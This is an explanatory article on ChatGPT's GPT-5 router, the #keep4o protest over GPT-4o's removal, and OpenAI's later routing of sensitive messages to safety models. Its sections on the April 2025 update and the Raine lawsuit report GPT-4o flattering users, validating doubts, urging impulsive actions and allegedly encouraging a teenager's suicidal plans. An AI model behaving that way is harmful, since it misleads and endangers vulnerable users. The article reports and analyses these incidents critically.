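# ChatGPT's GPT-5 router, the #keep4o protest and the routing of sensitive conversations

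## How the GPT-5 router worked and why it failed on launch day

GPT-5 is a family of language models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, the models came with a router, a component that checks each message and picks the model to answer it. OpenAI made this system the default for all signed-in users and removed the older models the same day, including GPT-4o, the previous default. The router broke on its first day. Users who missed GPT-4o protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and paying users got it back within days. In September, OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive messages to other models regardless of which model the user had selected, which set off a second protest.

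### The menu that the router replaced

OpenAI built the router largely to get rid of ChatGPT's model picker, the menu where users select a model by hand. The menu had grown with almost every release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, o3-mini in January 2025, GPT-4.5 in February, o3 and o4-mini in April, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in May, and o3-pro in June. Not every plan had all of these models, but a paying user could still see a list in which GPT-4.1 had arrived after GPT-4.5, and 4o and o4-mini were different kinds of model.

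"We hate the model picker as much as you do," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI planned to unify its two product lines in systems that "know when to think for a long time or not".

GPT-4o and its relatives are fast models, which start writing the answer immediately. The o-series are reasoning models, which first work through the problem in a long chain of thought. OpenAI trains them by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the new models, this training teaches them to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Reasoning takes more time and computing power. It is unnecessary for a birthday greeting but may be the only way to get a hard algebra problem right. Before GPT-5, users had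 to know which models were fast and which were reasoning models.

### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o. It announced "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, but the model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them against the evidence. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

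OpenAI thought the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked good alone. One of them added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The tests before launch did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead.

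This matters for the August launch because OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On prompts likely to draw out flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the new fast model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so these results could slightly overstate the improvement. The measurement on real traffic, which is better evidence, showed that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. So anyone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have got a less agreeable model even if the router had worked perfectly.

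### How the router chose

OpenAI described the router in a single paragraph, which appears almost word for word in the system card and in the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The system card also has names for the separate models behind the one label "GPT-5":

| Model | Role in ChatGPT | Model it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model, for most questions | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model, for harder problems | o3 |
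| gpt-5-main-mini | Replaces the fast model after a usage limit | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Replaces the reasoning model after a usage limit | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Reasoning model with extra parallel computing, on some paid plans | o3-pro |

The router chose between the first two for each message, based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it would need, and the user's stated intent. If a user typed "think hard about this", for example, the router was supposed to treat that as a request for the reasoning model. Paying users could also skip the router and select GPT-5 Thinking themselves. Once a user had used up an allowance, a mini version of each model handled the remaining messages.

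OpenAI trained the router continuously on what happened after it chose a model, and named three signals. These were whether users switched models, how often they preferred a given response (preference rates), and measured correctness. If a user got a quick answer and then picked the reasoning model by hand, the router had probably chosen wrongly.

Each signal had limits. Only paying users had a model picker at launch, so the data on manual switching presumably came from them and not from the much larger free audience. Preference rates are similar to the thumbs-up data that had helped make GPT-4o worse in April, and a router that learned from them alone could favor the model people liked over the one that was right. Measuring correctness should counteract that, but OpenAI did not disclose how much weight each signal had, or how it measured correctness on the many messages that have no single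 right answer.

It left out a good deal else. The newsletter The Batch, in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, listed the architecture of the router among the undisclosed details, along with the training methods and data. Nor did OpenAI's description include an error rate, or the point at which a question counted as hard enough for reasoning. Even the existence of a router had been unclear. The author of Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router*, a piece in an engineering newsletter, had asked Greg Brockman and Noam Brown, both of OpenAI, about it and got inconclusive answers until the system card settled the matter. VentureBeat described a router that assigned prompts to regular, mini, nano and pro versions, although according to the system card OpenAI made the nano model for developers. (Developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the API, choose a model themselves.)

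The label "Instant", which later accounts often use for the fast model, came after launch. On 7 August the picker offered GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. Five days later the choices became Auto, Fast and Thinking. In Auto, the router chose the model. The name "GPT-5 Instant" appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* by 3 October.

OpenAI presented this arrangement as temporary and planned to merge its abilities into a single model "in the near future". But OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, still described ChatGPT switching complex requests from Instant to Thinking.

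### Why use a router at all

OpenAI's official reason for the router was simplicity. At a press briefing before the launch, Altman called the old model picker a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Fortune). This was a decent reason, because most people don't want to learn what o4-mini-high is. The router could also give a reasoning model to free users who had never opened the menu and didn't know such models existed.

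The other obvious reason is computing cost. A reasoning model does extra work on every answer, so a company with 700 million weekly users saves a lot by keeping it for the questions that need it. OpenAI was certainly short of chips. "We're out of GPUs," Altman told The Verge the week after launch, in an interview that OODA Loop excerpted. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to push expensive requests onto cheaper models, just after paying customers' reasoning allowance had been cut. OpenAI then raised the allowance to 3,000 messages a week, which weakens the suspicion somewhat, though the company called the increase temporary.

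Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious theory in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, an essay for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argued that the router was the real release, and that its purpose was to make money from users who don't pay. A router can send "Why is the sky blue?" to a mini model at close to the cost of a web search. A request for the best drunk-driving lawyer nearby could be worth thousands of dollars to a lawyer, so ChatGPT might spend $50 of computing on it, contact several firms and collect a fee from the one that gets the client. On this view, the router would need only one more input, the commercial value of the question.

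That input is not among the four that OpenAI listed, and Doug and colleagues were openly describing a future product. Their evidence was circumstantial: OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo, who had earlier worked on making money from Facebook, and Altman had softened his stated dislike of advertising. The essay's revenue argument is weaker than its cost argument, because the claim that none of this could happen without routing has not held up well. OpenAI began letting free users in the United States buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and it kept the shopping after it stopped automatically routing free users to the reasoning model that December.

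In *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, the technology writer Ed Zitron cited an unnamed source at an infrastructure provider who thought routing might raise the cost of running ChatGPT rather than lower it. Each model has a long block of hidden instructions, which normally comes before the user's message. Because the block is always the same, a company can process it once and reuse the result, which is called caching. A router has to process the user's message first, and each change of model requires a different block. Zitron concluded that the saving from caching is lost and that some queries could use twice as many tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure computing).

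This claim seems too strong. The router could read the message separately, and the chosen model could still use its own cached instructions. But switching models mid-conversation does lose the stored work on the conversation so far, so the new model has to process that history again. This extra processing grows with the number of switches, and only OpenAI has the figures needed to tell whether it outweighs the saving from sending easy questions to a fast model.

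The outside researchers whom Goldman interviewed mostly liked the idea of routing but doubted the execution. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab studies routing, compared perfecting a router to building Amazon's recommendation system, which takes years. Jiaxuan You also suspected, but could not confirm, that the GPT-5 router sometimes split one query between models and combined answers that did not quite agree. Nothing in OpenAI's description supports this. Jiaxuan You also said that routing lets a company keep older models in use. That is sensible in general but fits this launch badly, because OpenAI routed between new models and withdrew the old ones.

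Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI platform Anyscale, saw a more practical advantage in being able to upgrade one part of a routed system without retraining everything. Aiden Chaoyang He of TensorOpera thought OpenAI had resorted to a router because it could not train one very large model, but expected companies to go back and forth between routing and merging for years. William Falcon of Lightning AI said the argument about routing missed the point, and that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

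### The failure of 7 August

Users began posting GPT-5's mistakes almost at once. VentureBeat collected several, including a wrong answer to the simple equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The next day Altman replied to complaints in a question session on Reddit and in a post on X. In the X post, as reproduced in Willison (2025), he wrote that the "autoswitcher", his name for the router, "broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised that it would seem smarter from then on. He also said OpenAI would show more clearly which model was answering, make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand, double the message limits for Plus subscribers and let them keep using GPT-4o.

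OpenAI also admitted in the same post, to less attention, that it was changing "how the decision boundary works" so that people would get the right model more often. The decision boundary is the line the router's classifier draws between messages for the fast model and messages for the reasoning model. If OpenAI had to move that line, the router had been choosing badly even while it was running. Sending more messages to the reasoning model makes answers slower and more expensive, but sending fewer means that more hard questions get a hasty reply.

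A router fault can do the most damage to users who ask hard questions. As an invented example, suppose that users ask 100 questions, of which 20 are hard. The fast model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, while the reasoning model gets 80% of the hard ones right. A router that sorts perfectly produces 72 correct easy answers and 16 correct hard ones, or 88 in total. If the router fails and sends everything to the fast model, the correct hard answers drop to 8 and the total to 80. Overall accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, but for someone who asks only hard questions, it falls from 80% to 40%.

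If the router is running but its boundary is in the wrong place, it might miss half of the hard questions. The ten that reach the reasoning model would then yield 8 correct answers and the ten that don't would yield 4, for a total of 84 across all questions. A complete outage lasting half the day would also average 84, so outsiders looking at the results could not distinguish Altman's two problems.

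Altman did not say where traffic went during the outage, so it is an assumption that all of it went to the fast model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported only that some queries had failed to reach the reasoning model. According to Doug and colleagues, the number of free users who reached a reasoning model rose sevenfold on the first day, so either a fair amount of traffic still reached it or the fault lasted only part of the day.

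The router didn't cause every bad answer, either. OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, and anyone who hit a usage limit got a mini model. The fast model was also a smaller improvement than the publicity implied. OpenAI's headline scores, such as 94.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, came from models set to high reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that without web access GPT-4o scored 44%, the new fast model 46% and the reasoning model 55%. For a user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and stayed on the fast model, the improvement on that test was two percentage points, which gives some support to Falcon's view.

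OpenAI appears never to have published a technical account of the fault. One of its status notices, which survives as IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), covers about six hours on 7 August. Another, OpenAI's *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025), covers the following day. Neither gives a cause or mentions the router. Both concern error messages, but a router that sends a question to the wrong model still produces an answer, just a worse one. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout", but Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* doesn't report what had broken. By contrast, OpenAI took about a week after the sycophantic update in April to publish a timeline, a probable cause and a list of the tests that had missed the problem.

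## The #keep4o protest and the return of GPT-4o, August 2025

Altman said the router was working again by 8 August, but the protest kept growing. Many users were angry that OpenAI had taken away the models they were used to, which a working router couldn't fix.

### The removal and the return

On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI removed eight models from ChatGPT's model picker: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Willison (2025) pointed out the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that OpenAI had given ChatGPT users no notice period. When users reopened old conversations, the nearest GPT-5 equivalent answered instead of the original model. Developers kept their access through the API. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Dana (2025) wrote that customer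 support had confirmed in June that no existing models would be removed when GPT-5 arrived.

By Friday there was a petition on Change.org, and GPT-4o dominated Altman's question session on Reddit. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an "evocative image" and replied that OpenAI was working on something, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Around noon Pacific time he promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage to decide how long to support it. He repeated the offer on X. In another post that day, which NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reproduced, he admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

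Reports differ on when GPT-4o returned. Quartz put it on Friday evening, 8 August, and Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* on 9 August. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt* gave Sunday 10 August, when Altman told a user "It's back!" and explained that the model was behind a setting called "show legacy models". The dates may differ because, according to Dana's timeline, GPT-4o appeared for some accounts on 8 or 9 August and vanished again on the 9th, while many Plus subscribers never saw the setting. The return was probably gradual and interrupted, and 10 August is the safest date for it because Altman had confirmed it by then.

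On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the picker by default for all paying users, with no need to turn on the legacy setting, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. A second setting brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for $200-a-month Pro subscribers because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs".

The same update introduced the Auto, Fast and Thinking settings, with Auto as the default. The weekly limit of 3,000 messages applied to Thinking, up from 200 for Plus users at launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash* noted that messages Auto switched to the reasoning model did not count toward the limit. A user who relied on Auto could therefore get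 more reasoning than one who always selected Thinking.

Free users got Auto but not GPT-4o. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly price left "a lot of vulnerable users in the lurch".

### What Altman said about attachment and notice

On 10 August Altman published a long post about users' attachment to particular models, which Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced almost in full. (Some copies are dated 11 August, presumably because of time zones.) Altman wrote that this attachment "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove old models that users "depended on in their workflows", which is a narrower admission than summaries suggest, and he did not apologize for separating people from a companion.

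He was more wary about companionship. He wrote that most users can tell fiction from reality but a small percentage cannot, and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce a fragile person's delusions. He worried more about subtler cases, such as someone who feels better after each conversation while drifting away from long-term well-being, or who wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to. He also thought that using it as a sort of therapist or life coach could be "really good", and wanted to treat adults as adults. He described all this as his current thinking, not yet an official position.

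At the dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships with a model, one-sided bonds like a fan's with a celebrity. Platformer reported that when asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o himself, he answered "I had not an ounce of that". But Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up* also quoted him describing a much larger group, the hundreds of millions of people who had no such relationship but had got used to ChatGPT supporting and validating them. People in this group could miss GPT-4o's encouragement without having thought of it as a friend.

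Altman promised notice in his post of 12 August: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment in an interview with The Verge, excerpted in TechYes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*. He wanted to give people "a heads up on when and how" any retirement would happen, as OpenAI already did for developers and enterprise customers. Neither of them gave a number of days or promised to keep GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that users deserved at least several months' notice. Dana, like many others, had taken the offer of 8 August to mean that the model was back for good, although Altman had tied the offer to usage from the start.

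### Bad answers, a colder manner and lost choice

Users had three complaints, which news reports often combined: GPT-5 gave bad answers, its tone was cold, and OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. Fixing the router could help with the bad answers, at least where it had sent a hard question to the fast model by mistake. The complaint about bad answers was also the easiest for OpenAI to accept, because it concerned a technical fault rather than a decision the company had made.

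Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who complained that a cheerful little paragraph had shrunk to a single sentence of "cut-and-dry corporate bs". That user missed GPT-4.5, so the protest was not only about GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable", so repairing the router did not fix the coldness. Sending more messages to the reasoning model might even have made things slightly worse for these users, since it scored a little lower on sycophancy than the fast model.

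Either a change of style or access to GPT-4o could help them. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and on 12 August Altman promised a warmer default that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reported.

Users who complained about losing the choice of model often had practical reasons. A subscriber quoted by Daring Fireball had used GPT-4o for ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for deep research and GPT-4.5 for writing, and canceled when OpenAI deleted this "workflow of 8 models overnight". Others had used one model to check another's answers, according to Gizmodo. Only the return of the model picker could restore either habit, because even a better router would still choose the model for the user.

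Turley's defense, quoted in aggregoctt's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, was that users had told OpenAI "over and over again" that they would love to have the choice made for them. He was probably right about most users. Altman reported that the share of Plus users who used reasoning models on a given day rose from 7% before the launch to 24% after it, although those models had already been in their menu. But OpenAI could have helped these users without removing the menu for everyone else, as it effectively conceded within five days by offering Auto alongside the old models.

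OpenAI had a stronger case on sycophancy, which had fallen in its tests from 14.5% of replies to under 6%. In the launch post, OpenAI warned that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction", though it thought other improvements would make up for this. A few days earlier, it had also admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The April episode had already shown that users can like a model that is bad for them, so some unhappiness was predictable even though OpenAI had good reasons for the change.

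This defense is limited because warmth and flattery differ. A model can be kind to someone while telling them that their business plan is terrible. OpenAI's tests measured flattery, so they can't show how much users missed that rather than ordinary friendliness. The defense also doesn't justify the lack of notice. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarized, thought that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that suddenly losing a model someone already relied on could be a real loss. These views are compatible, and together they favor withdrawing a model slowly. In *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, OpenAI later explained its decision to bring GPT-4o back by citing users who needed more time to move their creative work and users who preferred the model's warmth.

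### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The dataset contained 1,482 posts from 381 accounts after duplicates were removed. Two researchers read every post and applied whichever of ten codes fit. About 27% of posts (402) expressed attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% (192) expressed dependence on it as a tool, mainly for work, and 6% expressed both. Some users combined these complaints in a single sentence, such as "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

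The figure for work is probably too high. Only 55 posts, under 4%, had the code for productivity, so to reach 192, Lai must have included many posts coded "personal relevance". That code covers feeling valued, validated and understood, which sounds more like attachment. The attachment figure of 402 may be too low, since 489 posts had a code for treating the model as more than a tool.

Lai also tested whether complaints about lost choice went together with talk of rights, using a computer to search the posts for words on fixed lists. The lost-choice list ranged from mild phrases such as "suddenly changed" to words for coercion such as "forced", and the list for rights-based protest included "rights", "democracy" and "consent". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others.

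Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of about 1.85, meaning that rights language was about 1.85 times as common in posts about lost choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 2.68, so rights language could plausibly have been anywhere from 28% more common to more than two and a half times as common. Still, almost three-quarters of the posts that mentioned lost choice contained no rights language.

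The pattern changes when the posts are split by how strongly they put it:

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

Users who plainly wrote that they had no choice were no more likely than anyone else to invoke rights. The association comes almost entirely from the coercive group, in which 16 of 31 posts (51.6%) invoked rights. Lai connects this to reactance, the psychological theory that people push back when someone restricts a freedom they had, but treats the higher rate as suggestive because the group is so small.

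None of this can show that losing the choice caused the protest. OpenAI had removed the models for nearly everyone, so the study compares posts that mention the loss with posts that don't, rather than users who lost GPT-4o with users who kept it. An angry person might use both "forced" and "rights", and someone who already saw the matter as one of rights might choose "forced" for that reason. Lai acknowledges this limitation in the methods but calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" in the abstract, which is more than the data support. A better test would compare users who lost GPT-4o on 7 August with users who lost it later in the rollout, but probably only OpenAI has the data to do that.

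The measurements have problems too. The phrase "removed without consent" counts as coercive language, and "consent" alone counts as rights language, so one phrase could apparently score on both lists and that overlap could create part of the association. The word list also found only about a tenth of the posts that the human coders thought were about lost choice. The published figures imply that it flagged 83 posts, while the coders flagged more than 600. The missed posts ended up in the comparison group.

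The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79, so the posts were not independent of each other and a handful of people could be behind the 16 that matter most. AI may also have written some of the text. A pseudonymous poster called roon, whose remarks appear in Kellogg, said that many messages asking for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by GPT-4o. Another poster disputed this, but Lai kept automated accounts in the sample. Everyone in the sample had used the hashtag, so the percentages describe a few hundred protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

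### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August. Over 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito and GPT-5-Thinking, one of the models that users were complaining about, separately sorted the posts into six categories. They agreed on 82% of the posts, and Naito chose the category for the other 27.

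Emotional attachment was the main category for 58 of the Japanese posts (78.4%) and 29 of the English ones (38.2%). The English posts had more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI as a company. Naito reports the gap in attachment as an odds ratio of 5.88 (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09). The odds compare posts in that category with the rest, and were 58 to 16 in Japanese (about 3.6) and 29 to 47 in English (about 0.6). An odds ratio is a different measure from Lai's; as a risk ratio, the gap would be about 2.1.

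Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to see themselves through their relationships and Westerners as independent individuals. That is possible, but the study did not measure how people saw themselves, and a post's language does not establish where its writer lives. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which may have widened the gap because posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used 150 posts, did not adjust for other differences between the groups, and relied on search terms such as "4o" that favored people who missed the model. Still, the gap is too large to be easily explained by chance.

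Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about GPT-5's performance, and hardly any asked for a better router, even though Naito began collecting them the day after the router failed. The search would have missed many people who were simply annoyed by a wrong answer, because they had less reason to mention GPT-4o.

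## Routing sensitive conversations to other models, September and October 2025

On 26 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, Matthew and Maria Raine filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that centered on the model. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April. The lawsuit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

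### The Raine lawsuit and the plan of 2 September

The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and encouraged his suicidal plans over several months. They blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy, which they regard as deliberate design choices. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, also reported that OpenAI's systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content. According to the lawsuit, the systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

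OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively. A California court has since coordinated a number of similar cases into one proceeding. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

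OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The post mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone, and admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. So a high count of referrals to help, like the one in OpenAI's court filing, can't by itself show that the safeguards kept working. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content, sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and let through answers they should have blocked.

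A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a new use for the router, which OpenAI had built to sort easy questions from hard ones. The router would soon also detect signs of "acute distress" and send those conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The same post promised parental controls within a month.

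The company faced pressure from other cases besides the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) covered the plan alongside a report that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself, and a mother's account of her daughter asking ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. OpenAI said the work was already under way, which is plausible, since it had written about emotional dependency in early August. The lawsuit probably affected the timing and the publicity more than the basic idea.

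OpenAI preferred reasoning models because it trained them with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers. A fast model relies on learned patterns of response, which may become less reliable in a long, intimate conversation, while a reasoning model can reconsider the rules at each message. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick with adversarial prompts. The second result has limited relevance to distressed teenagers, who usually aren't trying to trick the model, and the announcement gave no figures for conversations with people in distress.

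### What users found in late September

In the last week of September, subscribers started noticing that a model other than GPT-4o was sometimes answering them. Some posted evidence on X on 27 September. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Turley said that the router worked message by message and that any switch was temporary. For example, if a user selected GPT-4o and asked for a soup recipe, GPT-4o would answer. If the user then wrote about a parent's death, a different model might answer, and GPT-4o could answer again when the user returned to the soup. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

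The trigger in Turley's statement was "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. It includes a cheerful message about a new baby or a question about a medical test. The Decoder reasonably took this as an extension of the September plan, although OpenAI's promise in its 2 September post was to route "some sensitive conversations", with acute distress given only as an example. Still, a reader of that post would hardly have expected OpenAI to reroute messages about ordinary feelings. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be.

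OpenAI had also widened the range of models that could receive these messages. Turley wrote that they might go to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model "designed to handle these contexts with extra care". Users believed they had found this GPT-5 model because the technical data accompanying some replies listed the responding model as gpt-5-chat-safety, a label that appeared nowhere in OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI had confirmed the routing and the existence of a more careful GPT-5 model, but Turley's statement did not mention that label. The Decoder also reported signs of another hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might be illegal.

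The most detailed user investigation was *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous Lex (2025). Lex examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona that had its own name, picked out those that gpt-5-chat-safety had answered, and sorted the user's messages in them by intent. These messages included mild expressions of affection and questions about the persona itself, with no sign of distress. Lex concluded that the router served to police one-sided emotional bonds with the model rather than to respond to crises.

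Lex's evidence shows that the trigger went beyond acute distress, since a single rerouted harmless message is enough to establish that. It can't show how often this happened to other people, because it covers only 48 exchanges involving one named persona. Lex also had to guess what triggered the router from the messages it moved.

A more charitable explanation for some of the odd cases is that OpenAI was worried about mania and emotional reliance as well as suicide. People who are manic or emotionally reliant on a chatbot don't always seem sad. OpenAI's August post gave the example of someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep, and a classifier that detected only sadness would miss that person. Cheerfulness alone would therefore not rule out rerouting a message, even though a friendly remark to a chatbot is not an emergency.

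### Notice, choice and ordinary feelings

Many users objected first to the secrecy. They could ask which model was active, but would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that ChatGPT still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. The user was willing to accept GPT-5 and mainly wanted to know "who I'm talking to".

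OpenAI's position was weak here. It had announced the plan, so Lex's word "undisclosed" is too strong, but it had not told users when the test began or marked the affected replies. In August, after the original router failed, Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering. A small label with the model's name would have kept that promise without letting users turn off the routing. A notice might embarrass someone in crisis or make them feel rejected, but Turley did not raise that concern in his statement, and a neutral label need not mention safety.

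Other users would have objected even to a clearly labeled switch. One subscriber quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance," and called the model picker "basically UI theater". Lex cited the principle Altman had stated earlier in September, that OpenAI should treat adult users like adults, and argued that swapping models silently might break Australian consumer law.

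Subscribers resented the routing more because they were paying for GPT-4o. One Plus subscriber complained in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that it was impossible to keep a chat on GPT-4o, "even though that's what I'm paying for". The safety router would rarely have affected someone who used GPT-4o to write code, but many subscribers wanted the model for its warmth, and they lost it in the kind of conversation they were paying for, such as one about a divorce.

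OpenAI offered no way to opt out. It described the routing as part of a broader effort to strengthen safeguards and learn from real use, dev.ua reported. There is a decent case for not offering an opt-out, because people in a crisis may be the least likely to choose a more cautious model, and an opt-out could remove the protection from those who need it most. Nield, who compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls stuck on, also thought that OpenAI clearly had a responsibility to vulnerable users, especially young ones. In their complaint, the Raine family fault OpenAI for letting the conversation continue at all, and having another model answer one message is mild compared with cutting someone off.

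The Decoder reported that users found the system patronizing and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Lex argued that if OpenAI justifies the router as a response to "acute distress", it implies that everyone whose messages the router moves is a potential crisis case. That would almost certainly be wrong for most of them.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

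Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As an illustration, take 100,000 users, of whom 150 would be in this group, and assume that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (Both accuracy figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published the router's.)

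| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 150 | 143 | 7 |
| No such signs | 99,850 | 999 | 98,851 |

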